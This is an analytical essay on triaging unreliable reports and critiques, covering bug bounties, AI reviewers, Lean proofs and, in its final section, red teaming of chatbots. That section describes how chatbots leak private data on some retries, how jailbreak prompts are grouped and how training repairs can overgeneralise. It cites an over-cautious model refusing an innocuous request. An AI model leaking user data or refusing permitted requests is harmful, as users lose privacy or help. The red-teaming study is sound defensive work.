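An average can hide one very serious flaw. Suppose nine of the flaws would each lose the library 20 hours and the tenth would lose it 1,000, and that the check is equally likely to miss any of them. The expected loss is then 118 hours, more than the check saves. The programmer can avoid this by fully reviewing every report that claims serious harm. If there are 20 such reports and only the one about the serious flaw is true, the total work is about 46 hours and the expected loss falls to 18 hours.

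An AI model could do the first check. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on 9,942 public reports from HackerOne, 8,542 of which companies had accepted. From the text alone, GPT-5 kept 91% of the valid reports but rejected only 28% of the invalid ones. Many of its mistakes were on reports about flaws in products the company had not asked anyone to test, or reports whose evidence was in a screenshot or video. RoBERTa, a much smaller model that the researchers trained on past decisions, kept 96% of the valid reports and rejected 43% of the invalid ones.

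GPT-5 did much better when the researchers also gave it up to three similar past reports, with the reasons for any rejections. It then kept 89% of the valid reports and rejected 86% of the invalid ones. The researchers tried this on only one class of flaw, information disclosure.

Applied to the programmer's 100 reports, and assuming that the AI checks take none of her time, these rates give:

| First check | True reports kept | False reports kept | Hours of work | Worth using if a missed flaw costs less than |
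|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 100 | – |
| Three-minute look | 9 | 18 | 32 | 68 hours |
| GPT-5, text only | 9.1 | 65 | 74 | 29 hours |
| RoBERTa, trained on past decisions | 9.6 | 52 | 61 | 88 hours |
| GPT-5 with similar past reports | 8.9 | 13 | 22 | 72 hours |

The last column shows the hours saved per flaw lost. RoBERTa saves less time than GPT-5 with past reports but loses fewer flaws, so it suits a queue where flaws are more serious. The table is only a rough guide to other queues. Only 14% of the HackerOne reports were invalid, and a queue where 90% of reports are false may contain different kinds of mistake. Past reports may also help less with a flaw unlike any seen before. In the researchers' example of a corrected mistake, the new report cited the old one the system had retrieved.

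DARPA's final tested the same skill on a small scale. The organisers sent the systems 13 warnings of the kind that code-scanning tools produce, eight of them valid, and gave up to one point for each correct verdict. The two highest scores, 9.7 and 8.5, went to systems that relied mainly on a language model's judgement. Systems that waited to give a verdict until they had triggered the flaw scored between 1.0 and 6.2. But some systems stopped working partway through the competition, so the scores aren't a clean comparison of the methods.

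### Rereading what the check rejects

The programmer can see which of the reports she kept were false, but she can't tell which of the ones she rejected were true unless she reviews some of them in full. She should pick these at random, because the ones that look doubtful to her are not a fair sample.

In ten batches of 100, her check rejects 730 reports, of which ten are true. If she rereads a tenth of the rejected reports, she finds one true report on average, and about a third of the time she finds none. So the sample is too small to measure accurately how many true reports a good check loses. But if the check lost half of the true reports, the sample would contain about five true ones, and the chance of finding none would be under 1%. Rereading the sample adds about seven hours to the 32 that each batch already takes.

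Rereading matters most when the reports change. A filter trained in 2025 to reject long reports that read like a language model's writing would have saved curl's maintainers a lot of work, but by spring 2026 it would also have rejected most reports of real vulnerabilities.

### GiveWell's trial

GiveWell's trial shows what the first check costs in practice. Between May and September 2025 it used AI to criticise its research in six grant areas: water chlorination, treatment of malnutrition, syphilis screening, malaria vaccines, preventive malaria drugs and bed nets. An AI model first summarised the academic literature in 15 to 20 pages. A model then read the summary with GiveWell's own documents, thought of 20 to 30 criticisms, checked whether the documents already dealt with them, and selected the best 15. (In the malnutrition area, GiveWell ended up with about 25.)

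GiveWell staff spent about 15 minutes setting up each run and an hour reviewing the results. They judged about 85% of the critiques unlikely to affect their conclusions or based on misunderstandings. At that rate, a run of 15 critiques yields about 2.25 useful ones, or one for every 33 minutes of staff time. By December 2025, GiveWell's informal impression was that about 30% were useful, which would cut the time to 17 minutes.

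The results for each area give a similar figure. Staff found 17 issues worth considering further, or one for every 26 minutes of sorting, but they had already thought of 11 of them. Each new issue therefore took 75 minutes on average, or somewhat longer if the three separate runs on preventive malaria drugs took extra time. These figures don't include the time needed to investigate the issues, since "useful" meant only that a critique deserved investigation.

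One of the six new issues was that malnutrition programmes weigh children on admission, when they are at their worst, and again on discharge, so some of the apparent recovery would have happened without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate of the benefit, but it did not expect the trial as a whole to change its grants much.

GiveWell found AI "not helpful for filtering its own results", even though the instructions told the model to discard weak critiques. One likely reason is that the same missing information causes both the bad critique and the failure to discard it. For example, a model that doesn't know which data sources GiveWell uses may attack a source that GiveWell doesn't use, then fail to see that the criticism is irrelevant. A reply, *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem*, attributes the limitations to using a single pass and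 proposes a six-stage system with several AI agents. More stages should help most if a later stage has information the critic lacked, as GPT-5 did when it had past rejections to compare.

A reader of GiveWell's forum post asked whether its researchers could have achieved more by spending the same time studying the literature themselves. GiveWell had not compared the two rigorously, but the method seemed worthwhile to it for subjects it had studied little, such as syphilis treatment, and not for bed nets, which it had studied for years.

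### How curl routes reports by severity

Under the rule curl adopted in October 2026, only flaws of high or critical severity stay in the private queue. Reporters who are unsure can start there, and the team will tell them where the report belongs. According to Stenberg, the team could quickly judge over 90% of recent years' submissions to be below high severity. Curl received ten reports a day for part of October, and at that rate the rule would leave about one a day in the private queue.

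*Scrutinize our assessments* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how curl handles the public reports. A maintainer first tags each possible vulnerability ASSESS, and anyone may comment on whether it is real and how serious it is. The team then replaces the tag with NONE, LOW or MEDIUM. NONE means the report describes an ordinary bug at most. The maintainers add a fix for a low or medium flaw to the public code as soon as it works. Under curl's published policy, they prepare fixes for more serious flaws in private and make them public at most 48 hours before the release.

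How well the rule works depends on which mistakes reporters tend to make. A reporter who mistakes a serious flaw for a minor one and reports it publicly alerts attackers to it. Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because reporters almost never understate a flaw's severity. They often overstate it, but this does little harm because the report arrives privately and the team redirects it.

Senders still shouldn't make the final decision on severity, because both people and AI models judge it poorly. curl's team sets the level itself after considering, among other things, how hard the attack is and how many users have the affected settings. It refuses to use the standard numerical score for vulnerabilities, which it considers broken. Maintainers can also miss a public report. Few of the early public reports mentioned security in the title, and Stenberg hoped that somebody would notice if the team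 missed one.

### Expert review by a neutral judge

Expert review takes more resources than any other filter, so its timing matters. SRLabs starts its code audits by hand and brings in AI late, once its reviewers understand the system. Otherwise the reviewers would have to sort the AI's findings before they knew enough to judge them.

It also matters who the expert is, because a builder has a reason to dismiss criticism and a critic who is paid for each flaw has a reason to exaggerate. In the Red Team Challenge, a 2020 trial in psychology, a neutral arbiter, Ruben Arslan, decided which problems counted. Nicholas Coles and colleagues offered a finished manuscript for criticism. The organisers chose five reviewers with different expertise from 22 volunteers, paid each $200, and gave them three weeks and full access to the data, materials and code. The announcement, reprinted in *Get your research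 project reviewed by the Red Team* (2020), promised $100 to charity for every new "critical problem", up to a total of $2,000.

In *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) write that the reviewers submitted 107 reports. Arslan read them with the authors' responses and found 18 separate critical issues, or 17% of the total. Five were major, including two unknown limitations of the study's key manipulation and an inadequate calculation of how many participants it needed. Arslan valued major issues at $100 each and minor ones at $10 or $20, so the charity received $660. It would have received $1,800 at the flat rate in the announcement. Including the reviewers' fees, the challenge cost $1,660, or $332 for each major issue.

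The authors postponed submission and began a new study to address some of the problems. Lakens and Tiokhin had only one manuscript and no comparison group, so they conclude only that the method is feasible. They had worried that co-authorship would discourage harsh criticism, since a reviewer who showed that a paper was unpublishable would lose the reward. The reviewers later said the donations had not motivated them much and that they simply enjoyed finding problems for decent pay.

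A sender's reputation may also influence how experts judge a report. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar HackerOne reports with different outcomes. The sender with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of them and the sender with the lower reputation in 25%, while the rest had equal reputations. The researchers suspect that reviewers are more lenient towards well-known senders. But accepted reports raise a sender's reputation, so better results may partly explain the higher reputations, and well-known senders may also supply better evidence. In the study's main example, the two reports also went to different organisations, and the flaw may have been more serious for one than for the other. A blue team could test for bias by hiding senders' names during review.

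### Appeals

curl explains every rejection and eventually publishes all reports, including the invalid ones, so outsiders can find mistakes the team has made. If somebody objects to a public assessment with a convincing argument, the team can reconsider it.

Appeals can recover lost flaws in less time than random rereading. The programmer's check rejected one true report and 72 false ones. Suppose the sender of a true report appeals half the time and the sender of a false one a tenth of the time. She then gets about 7.7 appeals per batch and recovers half a flaw on average, or about 15 hours of work per flaw. Rereading rejects at random takes 73 hours per flaw. But she can't tell from the appeals how many flaws she is missing, because some senders never appeal. Appeals also become less useful if an AI writes them, since senders of false reports can then object to every rejection without effort.

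### Making senders check their own reports

Payment rules affect how many poor reports people send, while filters deal with those that have already arrived. Under an ordinary bug bounty, a company pays only for valid reports. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, prove that in their model of such a scheme, hackers motivated by money will not check their discoveries before reporting them. If a fifth of a hacker's discoveries are real, sending them all earns the same bounties as checking them and sending only the real ones, but takes less work.

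They compared three remedies: accepting reports only from hackers with a high enough share of valid ones, limiting how many reports each hacker may send, and raising the bounty but deducting something for each invalid report. In numerical examples, the organisation's net benefit rose by the following amounts over an ordinary bounty:

| Rule | All hackers good at checking | Some hackers bad at checking |
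|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The deduction works best with a mixed group because each hacker can decide how much checking is worthwhile. A minimum accuracy requirement makes hackers who are bad at checking either spend too long checking or leave. A badly chosen limit on reports can leave the organisation worse off than having no rule. The percentages depend on the formulas Laszka and colleagues assumed for how quickly hackers find and check flaws.

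HackerOne let companies set a minimum accuracy and a limit on reports, and said that the two together had reduced invalid reports from 54% to around 25%. This is HackerOne's own before-and-after comparison, and it doesn't show how many valid reports the rules kept out. A minimum accuracy is also hard to apply to newcomers, who have no record. Bounties need new people to look for bugs, but if a scheme lets newcomers in, a barred sender can return under a new name.

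A deposit is another way to charge for bad reports. Suppose a valid report earns a reward *b*, an invalid one loses a deposit *d*, and the sender thinks the report is true with probability *p*. Sending it pays if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*d*, which is the same as

p > d/(b + d).

The reader's threshold is *c*/*V*, the cost of checking divided by the value of a finding, and the best deposit makes the reporter's threshold equal to it. If the reader's threshold is 5%, the right deposit for a reward of $1,000 is about $53. A deposit of $1,000 would discourage anyone less than 50% sure, including someone with a 30% chance of having found a serious flaw.

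Laszka and colleagues note that an earlier researcher proposed charging testers for the cost of processing their reports, but nobody had adopted the idea because it would deter too many people. It would work especially badly for curl, because without rewards a sender could lose the deposit but earn nothing.

Reputation points can have the same effect as an excessive deposit. HackerOne adds 7 points for a confirmed flaw, and takes away 5 for a report that doesn't describe a valid problem and 10 for spam. A sender who cared only about points, and expected to lose 5 if wrong, would report a flaw only if more than 42% sure it was valid. But senders also care about money, and companies often close a report as "informative", which deducts no points.

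Fewer senders can sometimes be better for a company, even when the senders are competent. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a later economic analysis, finds that more participants may make a bounty less attractive to the company. It also finds that a bounty can benefit the company even if hackers are inefficient at finding flaws, partly because it draws some of them away from attacking.

### How DARPA scored accuracy

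DARPA's organisers wanted to encourage experiments without rewarding spam. According to AIxCC, they multiplied a system's score on each challenge by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. The penalty is tiny at first and then grows quickly:

| Accurate submissions | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| 90% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 40% | 87% |
| 20% | 59% |
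| 10% | 34% |

Inputs that failed to trigger a flaw and repairs that failed to fix one counted as inaccurate. An input that triggered a flaw the system had already reported did not count against the system.

The formula encourages submissions that are likely to be wrong. If every accurate submission is worth the same, a system gains on average from any submission with at least a 12% chance of being right, however many it has already got wrong. For a system with ten accurate submissions, the first mistake lowers its score by less than 0.01%, and the eleventh lowers it by 1.4%.

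The organisers were much stricter about claims that two findings belonged together, such as a flaw and its repair. A wrong claim lost as many points as a correct one earned, so a claim was worth making only if it was more likely right than wrong.

Accuracy penalties decided second place. Before penalties, the company Theori led Trail of Bits by 227.0 points to 220.0, but it lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. In Zhang and colleagues' figures, the three systems that submitted repairs without triggering the flaw, including Theori's, lost between 7% and 10% of their points to the penalty. The other four lost less than 0.3%. Seven systems are too few to prove that these repairs caused the difference, and some of the repairs may have gained more points than they lost.

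A lenient rule made sense for DARPA because computers did most of the checking, so a false submission wasted little human time. A project with human readers would have to set its threshold by how much time they spend on each report. At curl's rough average of four working hours per report, a 12% threshold would be right if a confirmed vulnerability saved about 33 hours of trouble. The threshold should be far lower for a serious flaw in curl, because confirming one would save much more.

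## Should an unreliable contributor build or criticise?

Suppose the library's booking program has 50 parts and any flaw breaks it. The programmer's parts are flawed 2% of the time, and a tester catches 90% of flaws. A newcomer offers to help. The newcomer's parts would be flawed 20% of the time, and as a reviewer the newcomer would catch 30% of flaws. If everyone errs independently and the programmer repairs every flaw that somebody catches, the library's options are:

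| Newcomer's job | Chance that the whole program is sound |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Reviews as well as the tester | 0.93 |
| Reviews instead of the tester | 0.49 |
| Builds instead of the programmer | 0.36 |

These figures support Tao's advice, including the condition that unreliable critics should add to the work of reliable ones and not replace it. But they leave out the time the programmer saves when a newcomer builds, and the time somebody spends checking false reports when a newcomer reviews.

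### When a critic helps

A critic helps if the flaws that only this critic finds are worth more than the time it takes to sort the critic's reports. By the earlier test, a report is worth checking if its chance of being true times the hours it would save, *pV*, exceeds the hours of checking, *c*. If nobody else would have found a share *u* of the flaws the critic correctly reports, the condition becomes

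puV > c.

On a good team, *u* can be small. The booking program starts with one flaw on average, the tester leaves a tenth of a flaw, and the newcomer finds 30% of that, or 0.03 flaws. If sorting the newcomer's reports takes ten hours, the review is worthwhile only if a flaw would take up more than about 330 hours of the library's time. If nobody else had tested the program, the newcomer would find 0.3 flaws and the threshold would be 33 hours.

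### When a builder helps

If a builder gets each part wrong with probability *e*, and the checker catches a share *d* of the errors, a part is still flawed after checking and repair with probability e(1 − d). A program of *n* parts is then sound with probability

(1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ.

For 50 parts, this gives:

| Parts flawed when built | No checker | Checker catches 90% | Checker catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
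| 20% | 0.00001 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.2% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

Only the product e(1 − d) matters, where e is the builder's error rate per part and d is the share of errors the checker catches. Cutting the builder's errors to a tenth therefore helps exactly as much as cutting the checker's misses to a tenth. Longer programs need better checkers. With a 20% error rate and a checker who catches 99% of errors, the chance of a sound program falls from 0.90 with 50 parts to 0.37 with 500.

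An unreliable builder can save a lot of time if the checker is good enough. If the programmer needs four hours to write or repair a part, and checking a part takes one hour, the newcomer's program takes about 90 hours of other people's time, compared with about 250 hours for the programmer's own version.

The detection rate also depends on who made the errors. Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that a language model's code looks plausible even when it is wrong, which makes its faults harder to spot than a person's. If the tester catches 90% of human errors but only 80% of an AI's, the figure of 0.36 falls to 0.13 for the AI's code.

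### How good are AI critics?

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and trained OpenAI's CriticGPT on people's ratings of its comments. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. It also reported more imaginary bugs and made more trivial objections than they did.

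McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems the critic listed. They used a search that generated 28 candidate critiques and chose between them by a quality score plus a bonus for each problem listed. A larger bonus produced longer lists, with more of the real bugs and more false ones. They did not know which bonus was best for their purpose. By the critic's condition, a longer list is better as long as the extra reports satisfy puV > c, so a bank should choose a longer list than a hobbyist.

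CriticGPT also found faults in answers that people had approved. When it objected to an answer that one person had rated flawless, a second person who saw the objection lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate group of answers that one person had rated flawless, a second person who saw no critique did so in 6% of cases. In some of the 24%, the second person may have believed a false objection.

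By late 2025, false alarms had become much rarer in work with clear right and wrong answers. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, used one GPT-5 model to list objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and calculations, and another to remove false positives. The researchers checked 316 of the remaining reports and confirmed 263 (83%). GiveWell's AI critiques had done much worse that year, but many concerned matters of judgement.

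The GPT-5 checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted in their own papers. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers. If 83% of those are real, and the checker also found 60% of the real mistakes in these papers, the average paper has about 6.5 mistakes. Most are minor, but the human reviewers considered a third of the confirmed mistakes potentially substantive.

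In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, and tested how many of them twelve AI reviewers caught. The best caught 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. Two small models trained or adapted for reviewing caught less than 3%.

Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, caught 29% of the astrophysics errors when asked in one sentence for a referee's report, and 61% when given detailed instructions. Even with the detailed instructions, it never opened the cited papers, although it had access to them, and it caught only 27% of the citation errors. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, is required to retrieve the cited papers, and it caught 47%.

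For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to papers without planted errors were clearly false. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. The mathematics module of Skepthical, one of the competing systems, judged these objections, so both figures depend on its accuracy.

### Different critics, shared blind spots

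The value of *u* for an extra AI critic depends on how much that critic differs from the others. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together the systems caught 93. Three runs of the same model caught no more errors than one.

Together, the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking missed seven of 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, together they would have missed about one in 6,500. All seven were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure they took. A twelfth system of the same kind would probably miss them too.

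Litvak did not measure false alarms, but the best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and somebody would have to sort them. An AI can generate criticisms more easily than it can choose among them. Parsa and Rezaei (2026), in *More Than Mimicking Reviewers*, had a model produce 256 possible concerns. The best 32, chosen with knowledge of what human reviewers had written, covered 79% of the reviewers' concerns, weighted by seriousness. Methods that chose 32 using only the paper kept only 40 to 44%.

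Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives this as a possible reason why review systems had trouble with papers that their authors had withdrawn. However, those papers were also mostly in mathematics and physics, while the systems were designed for machine learning. Strict marking also makes the systems look worse than they are. In one case, the authors had withdrawn a paper because of a flaw in Lemma 9, and the AI review questioned whether that lemma was correct, but the judge did not count this as a match.

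Human reviewers are a low standard of comparison. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. Authors can also miss their own mistakes for a long time. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) quotes one who had overlooked an "embarrassingly simple bug" for months and had to change seven or eight pages after the tool found it. AI review is also so cheap that nearly all of *c* is the reader's time. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that a trial at the AAAI-26 conference cost less than $1 per paper, and that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones for technical accuracy, among other things.

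The same results show why an AI reviewer shouldn't be the only check on an unreliable builder. If the builder gets 20% of 50 parts wrong and the reviewer catches 81% of errors, the probability that the whole is sound is 0.14. With Litvak's pooled rate of 93%, that probability is still only 0.49.

### Finding errors by solving the same problem

An AI can also expose a person's error without reading their work, by solving the same problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. A world expert could do a typical one in about a day or less. Each answer was hard to guess, so two independent solutions were unlikely to agree by chance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 at an average cost of less than $3.

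The researchers had first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they learned that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors, and in every case the corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

The less reliable the solver, the more sorting this method requires. Suppose the experts get three of the 50 problems wrong, and wrong answers never coincide. Any solver will then disagree with the experts on those three, whether it is right or makes a different mistake. A solver that is right 98% of the time disagrees on about four problems in all, so about three quarters of the disagreements reveal an expert's error. A solver that is right 54% of the time, as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was, disagrees on about 25, and only about an eighth of those disagreements reveal an expert's error. Both solvers expose all three errors, but the experts have to recheck about six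 times as many calculations with the weaker one.

The method misses errors that both sides make, such as when both use the same faulty formula from a published paper. A strong solver can also raise false alarms. Without web access, Astra wrongly rejected two of the problems as impossible.

### AI builders and Lean

Proof assistants make a builder's error rate almost irrelevant to the soundness of a mathematical proof. For Lean, a widely used one, *d* is very close to 1 for invalid steps. An AI that gets each step wrong 99% of the time needs 100 attempts per step on average, but its finished proof is as sound as an expert's.

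Chandra and colleagues report that by October 2026, AI agents had solved several important open problems in mathematics. Two of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and a conjecture about percolation, have formal proofs. Some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise. A strict checker makes it safe to accept work from unreliable people as well as unreliable programs.

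But Lean doesn't check that the formal statement matches what people meant. Klowden and Tao imagine an AI that "disproves" Fermat's last theorem by allowing zero. A similar problem arose with problem 728, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Tao notes that an AI-generated solution was the first to address it explicitly, partly because the original wording was poor and allowed unwanted trivial solutions. Klowden and Tao also consider deliberate attacks, in which somebody could subtly alter a key definition in a shared library of formal mathematics. Lean would then certify correct proofs about the wrong object.

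Somebody therefore still has to check a series system, though a much shorter one. If a statement depends on 20 definitions and each is right with probability 0.99, all 20 are right with probability 0.82, however long the proof is. One remedy is for two people to formalise the statement separately and then prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent, so that a mistake survives only if both make it.

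The statement of Fermat's last theorem is short and any mathematician can read it, but a formal description of everything a booking program should do might be nearly as long as the program, with as many places for mistakes.

### Can a bad critique damage a sound system?

Tao's argument depends on the blue team being able to throw away a bad critique. Programmers who discussed his post disagreed about whether this holds for tests, which are small programs that check that a larger one behaves as it should. One trusted AI tools to write tests almost without supervision, because a wrong test is easy to delete. Another, who had worked on old programs, replied that a wrong test can do more harm than wrong code, because later programmers treat tests as the record of what the program is supposed to do.

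Suppose an AI writes a test that passes only if a library's loans page opens directly. Years later, an update redirects readers to the page through another address. This makes no difference to readers, but the test fails. A programmer then has to work out whether the update broke something or the test was too strict, and the person who approved the test has left.

A test that an AI writes for a software library starts as a critique, which the blue team can easily discard. Once the library's maintainers require every test to pass before they release an update, the tests form a series system, in which one wrong failure blocks the release. If each of 200 tests independently has a 0.5% chance of failing wrongly on a given day, at least one will do so on about 63% of days. A test that the blue team builds into the system therefore needs as much review as any other component.

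Suggested repairs carry the same risk. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes a crash in the security company's tool for detecting copied code. The user whose files triggered the crash asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a recursive function, filed a detailed bug report and submitted a rewritten version. The reviewer, who had written the original function months earlier, found the explanation plausible. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool no longer produced any output.

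The function had been correct all along. Two of the user's files had names that differed only in a capital letter, and a Mac treats such names as identical by default. The reviewer restored the old code, so the blue team could discard the bad critique. But it could do so only because its tests failed, the old version was still available, and somebody ran the tool and looked at the results. A project that accepted the repair as soon as the crash stopped would have lost a working program.

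### Do reviewers search less when they have an AI critic?

Tao's condition that unreliable critics add to reliable work can fail even if nobody decides to replace the reliable reviewer. If the library's tester relaxes because the newcomer is also reviewing, the newcomer makes up for only part of the loss. Because the newcomer misses 70% of flaws, the program is worse off than with no newcomer if the tester's detection rate falls from 90% to below about 86%. If the newcomer caught 70% of flaws, the tester's rate could fall to about 67% before the program was worse off. A weak critic is therefore a greater risk here than a strong one, if both make the tester relax equally.

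McAleese and colleagues gave some human reviewers a critique from CriticGPT to edit. The reviewers often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. The edited critiques were more complete than those written without help, and contained fewer false claims than CriticGPT's. But they were no more complete than CriticGPT's, so the reviewers contributed mainly by removing bad comments. They may have stopped searching once they had a list, or searched as hard as they would have without one and found little to add.

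Research on automation in other fields gives more reason to worry. According to Spinellis, people given automated recommendations are more likely to accept wrong suggestions and less likely to notice problems the system missed. The second effect would defeat Tao's condition.

A direct test would use a program with ten known bugs and a critique that lists five of them, and compare how many of the other five bugs reviewers find with and without the critique. The CriticGPT results can't show whether the critique changes that number, because they are ratings of whole critiques.

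Until somebody runs such a test, reviewers can search for flaws themselves before reading the AI's critique. This takes more of their time, but the AI can't influence their first search. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites a study in which reviewers received automated feedback on their reviews. Of these reviewers, 27% revised their reviews, which became longer and, in a blinded evaluation, more informative.

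### What has changed since July 2025?

AI tools have become much more reliable at some kinds of building since Tao gave the advice. Astra has a 2% error rate on physics calculations, so with a checker who catches 90% of errors, a series of 50 calculations has a 0.90 probability of being entirely correct. An AI with a 20% error rate would need a checker who catches 99% to do as well. Astra still needs a checker for long work, because without one the probability falls to 0.36. Cheaper models are still unreliable. GLM 5.3, with the same access to the web, solved 21 of the 50 problems.

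Tao now gives AI tools building tasks where Lean can check the work. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), he reported in June 2026 that AI was completing almost every formalisation task in one of his number-theory projects within hours. Just weeks earlier, skilled volunteers had needed weeks to claim and finish such tasks. This fits the 2025 advice, which allowed unreliable contributors to build if the red team was good enough.

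Faster builders put more pressure on the checkers. Tao describes mathematics as entering an era of "proof abundance", in which the ability to generate proofs has outpaced the rest of the subject. If builders produce ten times as much work with the same error rate, the share of errors that checkers miss has to fall to a tenth of what it was for the number of missed errors to stay the same.

In fields without a strict checker, the 2025 advice still holds for an AI that makes more mistakes than the expert it would replace. But Tao's argument also applies when the human is the unreliable contributor. For calculations like those in TheoPhysEval, where the strongest model corrected the experts, the same reasoning suggests that the model should do the calculation and the physicist look for mistakes. Physicists would then need to be better at finding mistakes than the 79 conference reviewers were.

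## What follows for red teaming of AI systems?

The library's booking program gives the same result whenever it gets the same input, so the programmer can usually confirm a report with one test. Suppose the library adds a chatbot built on a language model, and a tester reports that it revealed a reader's address. The programmer asks the same question and gets a refusal. The tester may still be right, because a language model's output is partly random and a question may produce a harmful answer only once in twenty attempts.

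### Flaws that appear some of the time

If the failure has a 5% chance of appearing on each try, the programmer has a 60% chance of missing it in ten tries. She needs 59 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. Checking a report therefore takes longer than for ordinary software, and a failed check is weaker evidence that the report was false. An attacker who can ask as often as they like also has a 95% chance of success after 59 tries.

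Some flaws show up only in how often a system produces a certain output. Microsoft's red team asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss, without specifying their gender. It ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. A male boss in all 50 pictures would have been strong evidence of bias, which a single picture could not provide.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that even a team that has tested more than 100 AI products can find a prompt that leads to a harmful reply and not know how often it works, why it works or which other prompts would do the same. People may also disagree about whether the reply is harmful. An ordinary security flaw is usually easier to reproduce, explain and rate for severity.

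Repairs differ too. The programmer can fix the password-reset page by changing a few lines of code, but the chatbot has no such lines because its answers depend on billions of numbers that training adjusts together. Its developer can train it further or add a filter that blocks certain questions or answers, and either remedy may remove many related failures at once. Microsoft used only English in the later stage of training that taught its Phi-3.5 models to refuse, but when it tested them in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, it found that the refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages.

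The same breadth can make a model too cautious. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites research on models that refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke. More training could also undo an earlier repair, because it changes numbers the repair depends on. The library should therefore keep every prompt that has caused a failure and try them all again after each update, along with harmless questions the chatbot ought to answer.

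Tao's point that a false report leaves the system unchanged is weaker when a developer adds reports to a chatbot's training data without checking them. A critic who wrongly objects to harmless answers then acts as one of the builders and makes the chatbot less useful.

### One finding or a hundred?

Suppose testers send the library 100 prompts, each of which sometimes gets the chatbot to reveal an address. The number of findings depends on how the programmer groups them:

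| Grouped by | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | 100 |
| General method | 4 |
| Kind of harm | 1 |
| Repair that removes them | Unknown until somebody tries a repair |

The last grouping matters most to a blue team, because it determines how much work the reports save or create. If one round of training stops all 100 prompts from working, the library has led to the repair of one flaw. Findings can be additive across groups, but within a group the second report adds much less than the first, and the hundredth adds almost nothing.

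The programmer can test a proposed grouping by giving the developer 50 of the 100 prompts to use in training and keeping the other 50 back. Suppose the held-back prompts worked 40% of the time before the repair. If they now work 2% of the time, most of the 100 were variants of one flaw. If they still work 40% of the time, the developer has taught the chatbot to refuse the 50 training prompts without fixing the underlying problem. The programmer also has to ask for the library's own address, in case the chatbot now refuses to give any address.

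The variants therefore have some value, since a single prompt would not have allowed this test. But counting them separately can badly distort an estimate of how many flaws remain. If two testers each send 50 prompts and no wording appears on both lists, the capture-recapture formula divides by zero. If the same prompts are grouped by method, and one tester used five methods and the other used four of those five, the estimate is five methods in total.

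The same attack may also work on several developers' models, especially if the models have similar designs or training data. A tester may reasonably count this as one discovery, even though each developer has to make its own repair.

### Two days at DEF CON

In August 2024, visitors to DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, tried out a public system for reporting flaws in a language model. They tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a filter meant to stop harmful requests and replies. Over two days, 495 participants wrote 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*).

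The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. They therefore had to state a purpose, which they did in a "model card", a public description of what the system was for and how well it performed. They deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious. A panel from the Allen Institute and UL Research Institutes, a safety organisation, judged whether each reported problem was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the card.

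Under the last rule, a single bad answer is rarely enough. If a card states that a chatbot refuses 98% of requests for private data, one failure is consistent with that claim, but ten failures in 100 requests are not. A chatbot that met the claim would fail that often in only about one in 30,000 such tests. This reasoning does not hold if the tester made thousands of requests and reported the worst hundred. The organisers' software prevented such selective reporting by recording every prompt and reply.

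Each decision was like a small peer review, so the panel began with quick checks and went further only with reports that passed them. It sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw wasn't significant. Most commonly, the participant had shown one example of a known type of failure rather than a systematic flaw.

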